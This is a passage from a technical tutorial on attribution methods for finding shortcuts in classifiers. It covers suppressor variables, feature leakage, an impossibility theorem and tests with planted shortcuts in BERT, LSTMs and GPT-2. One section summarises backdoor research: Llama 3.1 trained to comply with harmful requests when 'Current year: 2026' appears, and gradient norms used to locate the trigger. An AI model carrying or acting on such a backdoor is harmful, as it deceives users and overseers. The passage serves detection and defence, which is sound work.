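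Shapley values, which come from game theory, give sensible scores in both cases. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. "Morgan" contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so it scores 0.5. In the min example, each input contributes 0 if added first and 0.9 if added second, so each scores 0.45. Computing exact values for n features requires evaluating 2ⁿ subsets, so programs for images and text use approximations, the best known of which is SHAP.

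### Suppressor variables

Suppose that arthritis brightens part of the knee in an X-ray, but that the exposure setting also shifts the brightness of the whole picture. Let s be 1 for an arthritic knee and −1 for a healthy one, and let n be the shift due to exposure, which is unrelated to the diagnosis. The joint then has brightness x₁ = s + n, and an empty corner of the picture has brightness x₂ = n. A good classifier computes

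f = x₁ − x₂ = s,

which is right every time. The gradient is 1 for the joint and −1 for the corner, so the two look equally important, although nobody could diagnose arthritis from the corner. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It does not predict the label, but it helps to remove noise from a feature that does.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

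w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂.

If c is 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the real evidence, so someone who looks only at the top-ranked feature will see the suppressor and miss the real evidence. Gradients, IG and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever c was not zero. So did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Removing a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy gave the same result.

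#### Whether a suppressor is a false alarm

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and point out that popular attribution methods lack it. A radiologist who saw the empty corner highlighted might reject a good classifier. They also doubt that such a classifier "uses" the suppressor at all. Its output is s, which is independent of n, and a different exposure setting would shift x₁ and x₂ together and leave the output unchanged.

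By the definition of reliance given earlier, however, the classifier does rely on the corner, because editing only the corner's pixels changes the output. This is not a contradiction, because editing the corner is a different change from altering the exposure. The reliance can also matter in practice. If a new scanner prints text in that corner, the subtraction goes wrong and the classifier may start to make mistakes.

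The classifier does rely on the corner, as the gradient indicates. The high score is a false alarm only for someone looking for shortcuts, because the corner does not predict the label.

#### Corrections

Pattern, an older method by Haufe and others, replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the weight's feature and the model's output across the data. In the X-ray example, the covariance of x₁ with the output is the variance of s, which is 1. The covariance of the suppressor, x₂, with the output is 0, so Pattern gives it a score of 0.

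Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended this to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, with LIME or a similar method.
2. Compute that linear model's output on the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with this output, scaled by the output's variance.

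Suppose a classifier's inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best classifier is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which uses x₃ to cancel d. Its derivative with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero. In a simulation, gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP all gave x₃ substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it scores close to zero.

They also tested PatternLocal on synthetic images in which the classifier has to recognise simple block shapes against smoothed noise. The smoothing turns nearby background pixels into suppressors. When the shapes moved and rotated, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods but did no better than simple edge filters, which ignore the classifier. It also needs representative training data, and the same part of each input has to mean roughly the same thing. The second requirement is plausible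 for knee X-rays taken in a standard position, but much less so for holiday photographs or film reviews.

Two proposals from 2026 ask for more than most auditors have. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a blood glucose test that a patient takes after breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 points to diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but it is normal after 100 grams of carbohydrates. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, which is true for a given reading but absurd as a statement about breakfast. Martin and Haufe correct this by calculating what would happen if somebody set the other features to their values, instead of merely observing them. Breakfast then scores zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what,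 and nobody has one for the pixels of an image.

The other proposal is to remove the correlations between input features before training, a step called whitening. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 attribution methods on small synthetic images in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. The best three brought average precision almost back to its level without correlated noise, but the gains varied a lot between methods. They also trained a new model on each transformed dataset, so their approach doesn't help someone auditing a model that is already trained.

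A quick check is to measure whether a flagged feature correlates with the class labels in the audit set. A feature that doesn't may be a suppressor. But this check can wrongly dismiss a feature as a suppressor. Martin and Haufe point out that some features matter only in combination. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product, neither predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. The audit set may also lack a correlation that the training data had, as happened with the watermark on ImageNet's cartons.

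### Feature leakage

A gradient map can also highlight a place where the evidence would be in some other input. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, discovered this while testing the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, takes four steps:

1. Train a model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
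2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top k% of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new model of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second model's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average.

The researchers compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the model's error, so that the model learns to resist such changes.

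| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, standard training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive | positive and larger |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | mostly near zero | positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% | mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% | mostly positive |

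For the two ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. The researchers found the same with gradients of the loss, so the problem with single logits does not explain this result.

DiffROAR shows how much a new model can learn from the pixels, but the original model may have used different information. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

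Each BlockMNIST image contains a digit and a square, and the digit's position varies. Models trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged, so the models did not rely on it. Yet the gradients of ordinary models highlighted the square as well as the digit. In a version where the digit is always on top, the gradients of ordinary models highlighted only the digit. The researchers concluded that the square had been highlighted because other images have a digit in that position, and called this feature leakage. The gradients of adversarially trained models highlighted only the digit even when its position varied.

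#### The leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. Everything else is noise with a magnitude below 1/(10d). The model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of infinite width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that its least confident correct answer is as confident as possible.

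The theorem states that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. This gradient shows where the pattern can occur across the dataset, but not where it is in a given input. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier if there are several with maximum margin, and it does not cover deeper networks. But a network with 10,000 hidden units, trained on a version of the dataset with ten single-number blocks and no noise, behaved as the theorem describes.

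This can happen even with a very simple classifier. If an input has ten numbers, where one of the first five is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, a classifier can add up the first five. Its gradient is then 1 for each of those five, whichever one holds the signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this, because the product is zero wherever the input is zero. The same fix isn't guaranteed to work on BlockMNIST, where the square contains bright lines of its own.

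Adversarial training doesn't help an auditor much either, because it produces a different model from the one being audited. But leakage does less harm when the goal is to find a shortcut somewhere in the dataset. If a hospital tag can appear in any corner of an X-ray, a map that highlights all four corners is wrong for an X-ray with a single tag, but an engineer can still use it to decide where to look.

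### Conspicuous features

Sometimes a map highlights a feature mainly because it stands out. In a 2019 case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have looked different if the model had not learned the shortcut.

Networks learned to distinguish 4,800 images of cats from 4,800 images of dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Only the networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark to tell the classes apart. Their AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

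The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including IG and two kinds of LRP, to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its pixels scored about twice the image's average, however the network had been trained. Networks trained without any watermarks gave it the highest scores. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a shortcut or evenly spread in training explained 2–3%.

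Multiplying by the input seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers reversed the colour coding without changing the pictures, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, the watermark's relative score dropped for the epsilon rule of LRP and for a gradient-based version of SHAP, and mostly for IG as well. The study did not include plain input gradients, and it used absolute scores, which discard information about which class the watermark supports. Even so, the result weakens the horse example considerably. A highlighted watermark is a reason to test the model on edited images, but by itself it is hardly evidence of a shortcut.

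### Features that sit in no single place

Some spurious features, such as the length of a review, do not belong to any particular pixel or token, so no single score on an attribution map represents them. Suppose a classifier adds 0.01 to the positive logit for every token in a review. A review of 400 tokens gains 4 points, almost as much as the 5 points from "Freeman" in the toy classifier. But each token's score on the map is only 0.01 higher, so the effect of length is hard to see even if the scores add up correctly.

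Reliance on word overlap is also hard to detect from gradient scores, because a score for each word doesn't show how the model compares the two sentences. For example, an MNLI model that judges by overlap might respond to "judge", "thanked" and "lawyer" appearing in both sentences. High scores on those words would look reasonable, because a competent model would have to read them too.

Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a model that uses it may produce a map that highlights the outlines of objects, just as a model that recognises objects would. The gradient does contain the relevant information. If t is the amount of blur, the chain rule gives

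dF/dt = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dt,

which measures how the output responds to slightly more blur. But the auditor has to think of blur before calculating this. (Adebayo and colleagues used blur to test whether people can find an unnamed shortcut, as a later section describes.)

Clark and colleagues tested a feature of this kind, the overall lightness of a picture. They darkened half of 15,000 animal photographs and lightened half of 15,000 vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. To make the feature as easy to find as they could, the researchers coded each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation, which gave lightness its own channel.

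For four of the five methods, the lightness channel's share of the attribution mostly followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The exception was deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. It gave lightness a larger share in both darkened and lightened images than in normal ones, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

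### The impossibility theorem

It would be useful to have a method that avoids all of these failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved a limit on what one large class of methods can do. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, so the scores add up, as IG's do, to the change from the (average) baseline output.
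- It is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

IG and SHAP have both properties. The plain input gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The model class must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

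Now suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to small changes in one feature, and decides from the attribution score alone. Let sensitivity be the probability that the auditor correctly detects a response, and specificity the probability of correctly reporting that there is none, each taken for the model on which the auditor does worst. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

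Flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for both, does just as well.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the auditor cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Here are four possible models:

| Model | Between 0 and 0.8 | Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Score | Responds near the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | no |
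| B | x | x | 1 | yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| D | −0.25x | x − 1 | 0 | yes |

Models A and B have the same score, and so do C and D, but in each pair only one model responds to the feature near the input. The score depends on the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, so behaviour farther from the input can cancel or hide the behaviour near it. The proof constructs such pairs for any two local behaviours and any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the construction can put all the relevant behaviour into a single feature.

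So without further assumptions, a score of zero from IG or SHAP does not show that a model ignores a feature, and a high score does not show that small changes to the feature affect the output. For the same reason, the sign of a score does not reliably show whether the output rises or falls. A developer can also deliberately train a model so that its attribution maps mislead.

#### What the theorem leaves open

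The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attribution scores identified the features the output was most sensitive to. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

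These results are limited evidence about shortcuts, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel and the researchers had not planted any shortcuts. A watermark covers many pixels, and a method may highlight the whole mark even if it cannot predict the effect of changing a single pixel.

The theorem also concerns small changes, so it does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent. An auditor often wants to know what happens when a feature is removed entirely. IG measures that effect exactly if the baseline lacks only that feature, because it then gives the same score as deletion.

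Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for very small changes in a feature, the plain gradient reliably distinguishes models that respond to the feature from models that do not. This guarantee is modest, because "Morgan" and "Freeman" both had zero gradients in a review where the name decided the outcome.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the auditor sees the scores for one input and then has to decide. It does not rule out learning from the scores for thousands of inputs, or using scores to choose what to test next. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which is reliable but takes many runs. In their example, checking a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs, if the output cannot change faster than the input. The auditor also has to know which ten pixels to alter, and attribution scores may still help find them.

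## Choosing a method by testing it on shortcuts planted in text

Attribution scores can help an auditor decide which words to test, but different methods may give high scores to different words. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In one sentence, the L2 norm of the gradient gave "Eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and IG put it in between. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on names cannot tell from these scores whether it does.

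People's judgments about which words matter show what a good classifier should use, but a model with a shortcut may use something else, so these judgments don't settle which attribution method is right. Sarpong and Commey therefore see value in testing methods on models when the researcher already knows which features the models rely on. Bastings and colleagues create such models by planting a shortcut, which means deliberately inserting a spurious feature into the training data. They then check which attribution methods find it.

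### The planting protocol

The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the model might plausibly learn, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Draw real examples at random, insert the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and replace each label with the one the shortcut dictates. Add enough of these synthetic examples to make the training set 20% larger. Also build a test set that contains nothing else.
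3. Train two models of the same design, a clean one on the original data and a planted one on the mixture.
4. Check that the two models are about equally accurate on the original test set. On the synthetic test set, the planted model should score close to 100% and the clean one about 50%.
5. Apply each attribution method to the planted model's predictions on the synthetic test set, and rank the tokens of each text by their scores.
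6. Measure how close to the top of the ranking the shortcut's tokens come.

Step 4 confirms that the planted model relies on the shortcut. The labels of the synthetic examples are unrelated to the rest of the text, so the clean model can only guess. A model that gets nearly all of them right must be using the inserted tokens. In the experiments, every planted model scored at least 99.7% on this test and every clean model scored 50%. Planting the shortcut lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 points, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed it.

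The researchers used invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that did not occur in the original data. They planted three types of shortcut:

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label |

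For the two-token types, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original examples without changing the label, so that a token alone would not predict the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. BERT models trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which neither number means much alone.

#### Precision at k and mean rank

Let k be the number of tokens in the shortcut, which is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other types. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test examples. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the shortcut's tokens, averaged over the same examples. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair 1st and the other 13th, that text has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 13.

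Precision and mean rank can give quite different impressions of a method. In one test on an LSTM, the L2 norm had a precision of only 0.37 for a single planted token, but the token's mean rank was 2. The token often just missed first place, and somebody who read the top five words of each text would usually have seen it.

#### LIME

Bastings and colleagues compared the gradient methods with LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words hidden and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score. If the probability of "positive" tends to drop when "Freeman" is missing, "Freeman" gets a high score.

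LIME needs to run the model on many copies of a text, each with some words hidden. For a single token planted in BERT's toxicity data, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and 3,000 copies added little. Replacing the hidden words with the unknown-word token generally worked better than using the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token occurs when BERT is fine-tuned on the task.

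### Results on BERT and an LSTM

The researchers planted each type of shortcut in three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table summarises precision over the nine combinations of shortcut type and dataset. IG uses the logit and 1,000 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 copies with the unknown-word token.

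| Score | BERT: range | BERT: average | LSTM: range | LSTM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.42 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.82 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.88 |
| IG, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.84 |
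| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the L2 norm was clearly the best choice, but on the LSTM it beat only the mean. Its precision on the two-token shortcuts was about 0.5, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its design lets information skip past each layer, but they did not test this.

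A method that passes an easy test may fail a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but its precision on IMDB dropped to 0.35 when the shortcut also required a second token as context.

For IG, the baseline mattered much more than the number of steps. On BERT, with a single token planted in IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zero and 0.28 with the padding token. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Using the probability instead of the logit lowered IG's precision with the mask baseline but changed the plain gradient's results little.

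These results are dated. BERT has 110 million parameters and the LSTM about 5 million, and each figure comes from a single training run. But they are still a reason to be careful about copying a method from one kind of network to another.

### Why the reduction to one number matters so much

With a single token planted in IMDB, summarising the gradient vector by its L2 norm gave a precision of 0.99 on BERT, while taking the mean of the same vector gave 0.41.

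The mean ranks suggest that the sign is to blame. A random ordering of an IMDB review puts the planted token at rank 120 on average, so the typical review has about 240 tokens. The mean of the gradient put the token first in 41% of reviews. If the token had landed anywhere at random in the rest, its mean rank would have been about

0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 120 = 71.

The actual mean rank was 132, close to the 142 expected if the token came last whenever it did not come first. So taking the mean nearly always gave the planted token an extreme score, but more often than not with the wrong sign. Gradient times input shows the same pattern, with the token first in 59% of reviews and a mean rank of 106.

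BERT's design probably explains why the sign of the mean is so erratic. Before its first layer, BERT normalises the numbers that represent each token, partly by subtracting their average, so adding the same amount to every number has no effect on the output. The mean of the gradient is therefore zero in exact arithmetic, and the auditor is ranking rounding error, which tends to be largest where the gradient is large but can be positive or negative.

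A norm has no sign, so it cannot fail in this way, but it also doesn't show which class a word supports. An auditor who needs to know the class can rank the tokens by L2 norm, then delete the top ones to see which way the output moves.

This detail has affected conclusions in published work. Bastings and colleagues point to an earlier study that reduced both gradients and IG to their means and found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. A reader of that study might have given up on gradients for BERT.

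### Actor names in GPT-2

A token such as "#0" is an extreme shortcut because it looks like nothing else in the data and always matches the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses a more natural one. Its dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews in which a program has found the actors' names and can replace them. In the training data, one actor appears only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. One such pair was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler.

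They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews, with planted names in 0.3% of the training set, or 72 of 24,862 reviews. (One passage of the paper gives the share as 0.03%, which is a misprint.) They then tested it on about 10,000 reviews, each with the original actor and with each of the planted ones. These are the accuracies, averaged over four pairs of actors:

| Review | Original actor | Actor who matches the label | Actor who contradicts it |
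|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 87.4% | 33.4% |

A contradictory name thus lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified nearly every review with a contradictory name. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the effect depended on the actor. In negative reviews, accuracy fell by about 15 points for two of the positive actors and by less than one point for the other two.

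#### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues examined GPT-2's attention heads to find out how it processed the names. A head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The researchers replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output for the same review containing a neutral name. A few heads in the last layers accounted for most of the direct effect on the prediction. These heads put more attention weight on a planted name than on a random one, and the information they copied from the planted name favoured one label.

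This led to a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA):

1. GPT-2 gives its answer at the last token of the prompt, where the researchers compare the logits of two labels, A and B. For each head, calculate how much its output at that position adds to the difference between the two logits.
2. Keep the heads for which this amount, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
3. For each of these heads and each token i, multiply the attention weight on the token by the change in the logit difference that the head would produce if it copied only from that token.
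4. Add up the results over the heads.

In symbols,

HTA(i) = Σₕ aₕᵢ × LD(xᵢWₕ),

where aₕᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the token's representation just before the head's layer, Wₕ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, and LD converts the result into a logit difference. If a head puts 60% of its attention on "Freeman", and copying from "Freeman" alone would shift the difference by 5, the name scores 3 for that head. HTA requires one forward pass and no gradients.

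The researchers compared HTA with IG and LIME on 1,000 positive reviews, testing each review once with the negative actor's name and once with a random name. A good method should score the planted name higher than the random one. They used absolute scores, so methods were not penalised for getting the sign wrong. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG at every shortcut frequency. HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, which here is the chance that a planted name scores higher than a random one. But HTA left a wider gap between the average scores, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when the shortcut is unknown.

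The comparison left out the L2 norm of the gradient, which had done best on BERT, and IG had already done poorly on BERT with most baselines. So the comparison doesn't show that HTA is better than the best gradient method, or even that gradient methods work badly on GPT-2.

HTA also identifies the heads involved, which IG and LIME do not. When the researchers switched off the heads HTA selected in one model, a contradictory name reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that the model used those heads for the shortcut.

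HTA has its own weakness, which is that a high-scoring token is not always the source of the evidence. A token's representation in the later layers also contains information from the words before it. If GPT-2's representation of a full stop contains the meaning of the whole sentence, HTA may give the full stop a high score.

### Tests on larger language models

The closest test on a larger model comes from computer security. A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants so that a model misbehaves whenever a trigger appears. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained the phrase "Current year: 2026". They then tried to locate the trigger from a single prompt and the unsafe response to it.

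The method takes the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding and scores the token by that gradient's L2 norm. A clustering algorithm then splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger's length. Across five kinds of attack and four datasets, 81–91% of the tokens in the high-scoring group belonged to the trigger. When the model's ordinary task was SST-2, the group contained 91–97% of the trigger's tokens.

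This shows that the L2 norm can work on a model about 70 times the size of BERT, but the conditions were favourable. Half the training examples were poisoned, and the attacker included each harmful request both with and without the trigger, so that the trigger alone determined the response. The defender also started from a known failure. Gao and colleagues did not test other gradient scores, so the result does not show whether the L2 norm is the best choice for such models.

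*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports similar success on SST-2 with a score that combines gradients and attention. The score clearly distinguished rare planted words such as "tq" from the rest of the sentence.

Other recent comparisons on large models planted nothing, and their rankings disagree:

- *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes by language models and counted how many top-ranked tokens it had to mask before the wrong answer changed. Two versions of LRP needed two tokens or fewer on average and always succeeded. The plain gradient sometimes failed, and in one case it gave high scores to largely irrelevant words such as "Japan".
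- Nguyen and colleagues found IG more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad for choosing tokens with which to steer a model.
- Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, removed tokens from the inputs of six language models. Gradient scores based on the whole distribution of predicted words beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a large model may ignore the input and answer from memory, so that masking any part of the text changes nothing. It may also refuse to answer when the masked text looks unnatural. In either case, a masking test would not show whether the attribution was right. Planting a shortcut avoids this problem by establishing what the model relies on before anyone computes a score.

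There is no well-tested ranking of gradient methods for today's large models. The L2 norm is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute and has found planted tokens in both BERT and Llama, but an auditor should test it on the kind of model being audited.

### How far planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

Planted shortcuts are usually cleaner than natural ones. Bastings and colleagues planted rules without exceptions and used only shortcuts that consist of particular words, so their results don't cover word overlap, text length or writing style. Natural shortcuts may also come with redundant cues, such as "Morgan" and "Freeman", which can reduce a gradient to zero.

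ActorCorr is more realistic in some respects. Eshuijs and colleagues also let the planted actors sometimes appear in reviews with the other label. When names appeared in 0.1% of the training set and 80% of them matched the label, a contradictory name still caused a drop of about 4 points. The names are also real, so the model may have already learned in pretraining to associate an actor with good or bad films.

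Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, reused ActorCorr for this reason. They planted names in 5% of the reviews and trained only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Accuracy was 75.9% on unmodified reviews and 57.4% with a contradictory name, so GPT-2 is not the only model that learns the shortcut. But they describe planted cues as stand-ins for natural shortcuts, which are more diffuse and have causes that are much harder to isolate.

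There is a little evidence that methods tested on planted names also find natural shortcuts. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", a shortcut nobody had planted, HTA gave its highest score to "10", while IG gave its highest to "annoy" and LIME to "vampire". But this is only one review, and "annoy" is a good reason to call a review negative.

Some natural shortcuts seem to sit in a few heads, as the actor names did, while others don't. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) studied models that complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", a bias that came from pretraining. Switching off some of their attention modules largely restored the expected preference for a correct answer.

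*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a more dispersed shortcut in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model is supposed to choose by the description. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 59% of 951 questions. On a sample of 320, blocking attention from each option's scoring position to its name in 4 of the 28 layers cut the rate from 67% to 16%. But no single head changed the rate by more than 9 points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the total effect.

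A method such as HTA, which discards heads with small effects, could miss much of a shortcut like Laya's. The ActorCorr experiments also suggest this, because as the planted names became rarer, more of GPT-2's components took part in processing them, and the most important head no longer distinguished them from random names. Strong planted shortcuts may therefore make HTA look better than it would be on weak natural ones.

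Planting a shortcut also tests only whether a method finds features that are present. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) edited SST-2 sentences and computed attribution scores for features inside GPT-2. The scores identified inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79, but deleted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. A method chosen by planting might therefore miss that a classifier treats the absence of a word as evidence.

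An auditor can still use planting to rule out bad methods. With a finished classifier and some labelled texts, the auditor can add a shortcut to the texts, train a copy of the classifier further on them, and see which methods find the shortcut. The copy has the same architecture as the model under audit, which matters because the results for BERT and the LSTM differed so much. A good first test is an invented token, followed by harder shortcuts such as an ordinary name, a pair of words, or a cue that is right only 80% of the time. A method that cannot find the invented token is unlikely to find anything subtler in the original model.

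## Turning scores on single texts into a list of suspect words

An attribution method scores the words in each text separately, and an audit set may contain thousands of texts. An auditor can pool these scores into one number for each word and class, then read the words from the highest number down. A name may score high in one review by accident, but it is worth testing if it scores high in 200. Pooling doesn't help when the score misses the shortcut in every text, as the mean of the gradient often did with the tokens planted in BERT.

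### How to pool the scores

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, pooled IG scores to find the words that a classifier associates with each genre of web page. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Compute IG scores for the predicted class, and sum them over the embedding dimensions so that each token has one score.
2. Divide all the scores in a text by their L2 norm.
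3. If the tokenizer has split a word, give the word the highest score among its pieces.
4. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text, and average each word's scores over the texts that the classifier correctly assigned to the class.
5. Discard words that occur in five texts or fewer.

Step 2 stops a few texts from dominating the averages. If the scores are plain gradients, it also cancels the shrinkage caused by confident predictions. But in a text without any strong cue, the division inflates the scores of words that hardly matter.

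The researchers also retrained the classifier 100 times on different splits of the data and kept only the words that appeared on the list in more than 60% of the runs. An auditor with one finished model usually can't do this. Retraining wouldn't remove most shortcuts anyway, because a spurious feature of the whole dataset tends to appear in every run. The word "monday" was a keyword for opinion pieces in all 100 runs, and "1867" was a keyword for narratives in 92. Both look like quirks of the corpus, though nobody tested whether the classifiers relied on them.

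Averaging signed scores can also hide words that the classifier uses. If "not" adds 0.4 to the positive logit in half of the reviews that contain it and subtracts 0.4 in the other half, its average is 0 and it drops off the list, even though the classifier uses it in all of those reviews. *TopEx* (2023), which pools Shapley values, takes absolute values first. This would keep "not" on the list but hides which class each word supports. An auditor can avoid both problems by averaging the positive and negative scores separately for each class.

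### Correcting for frequency

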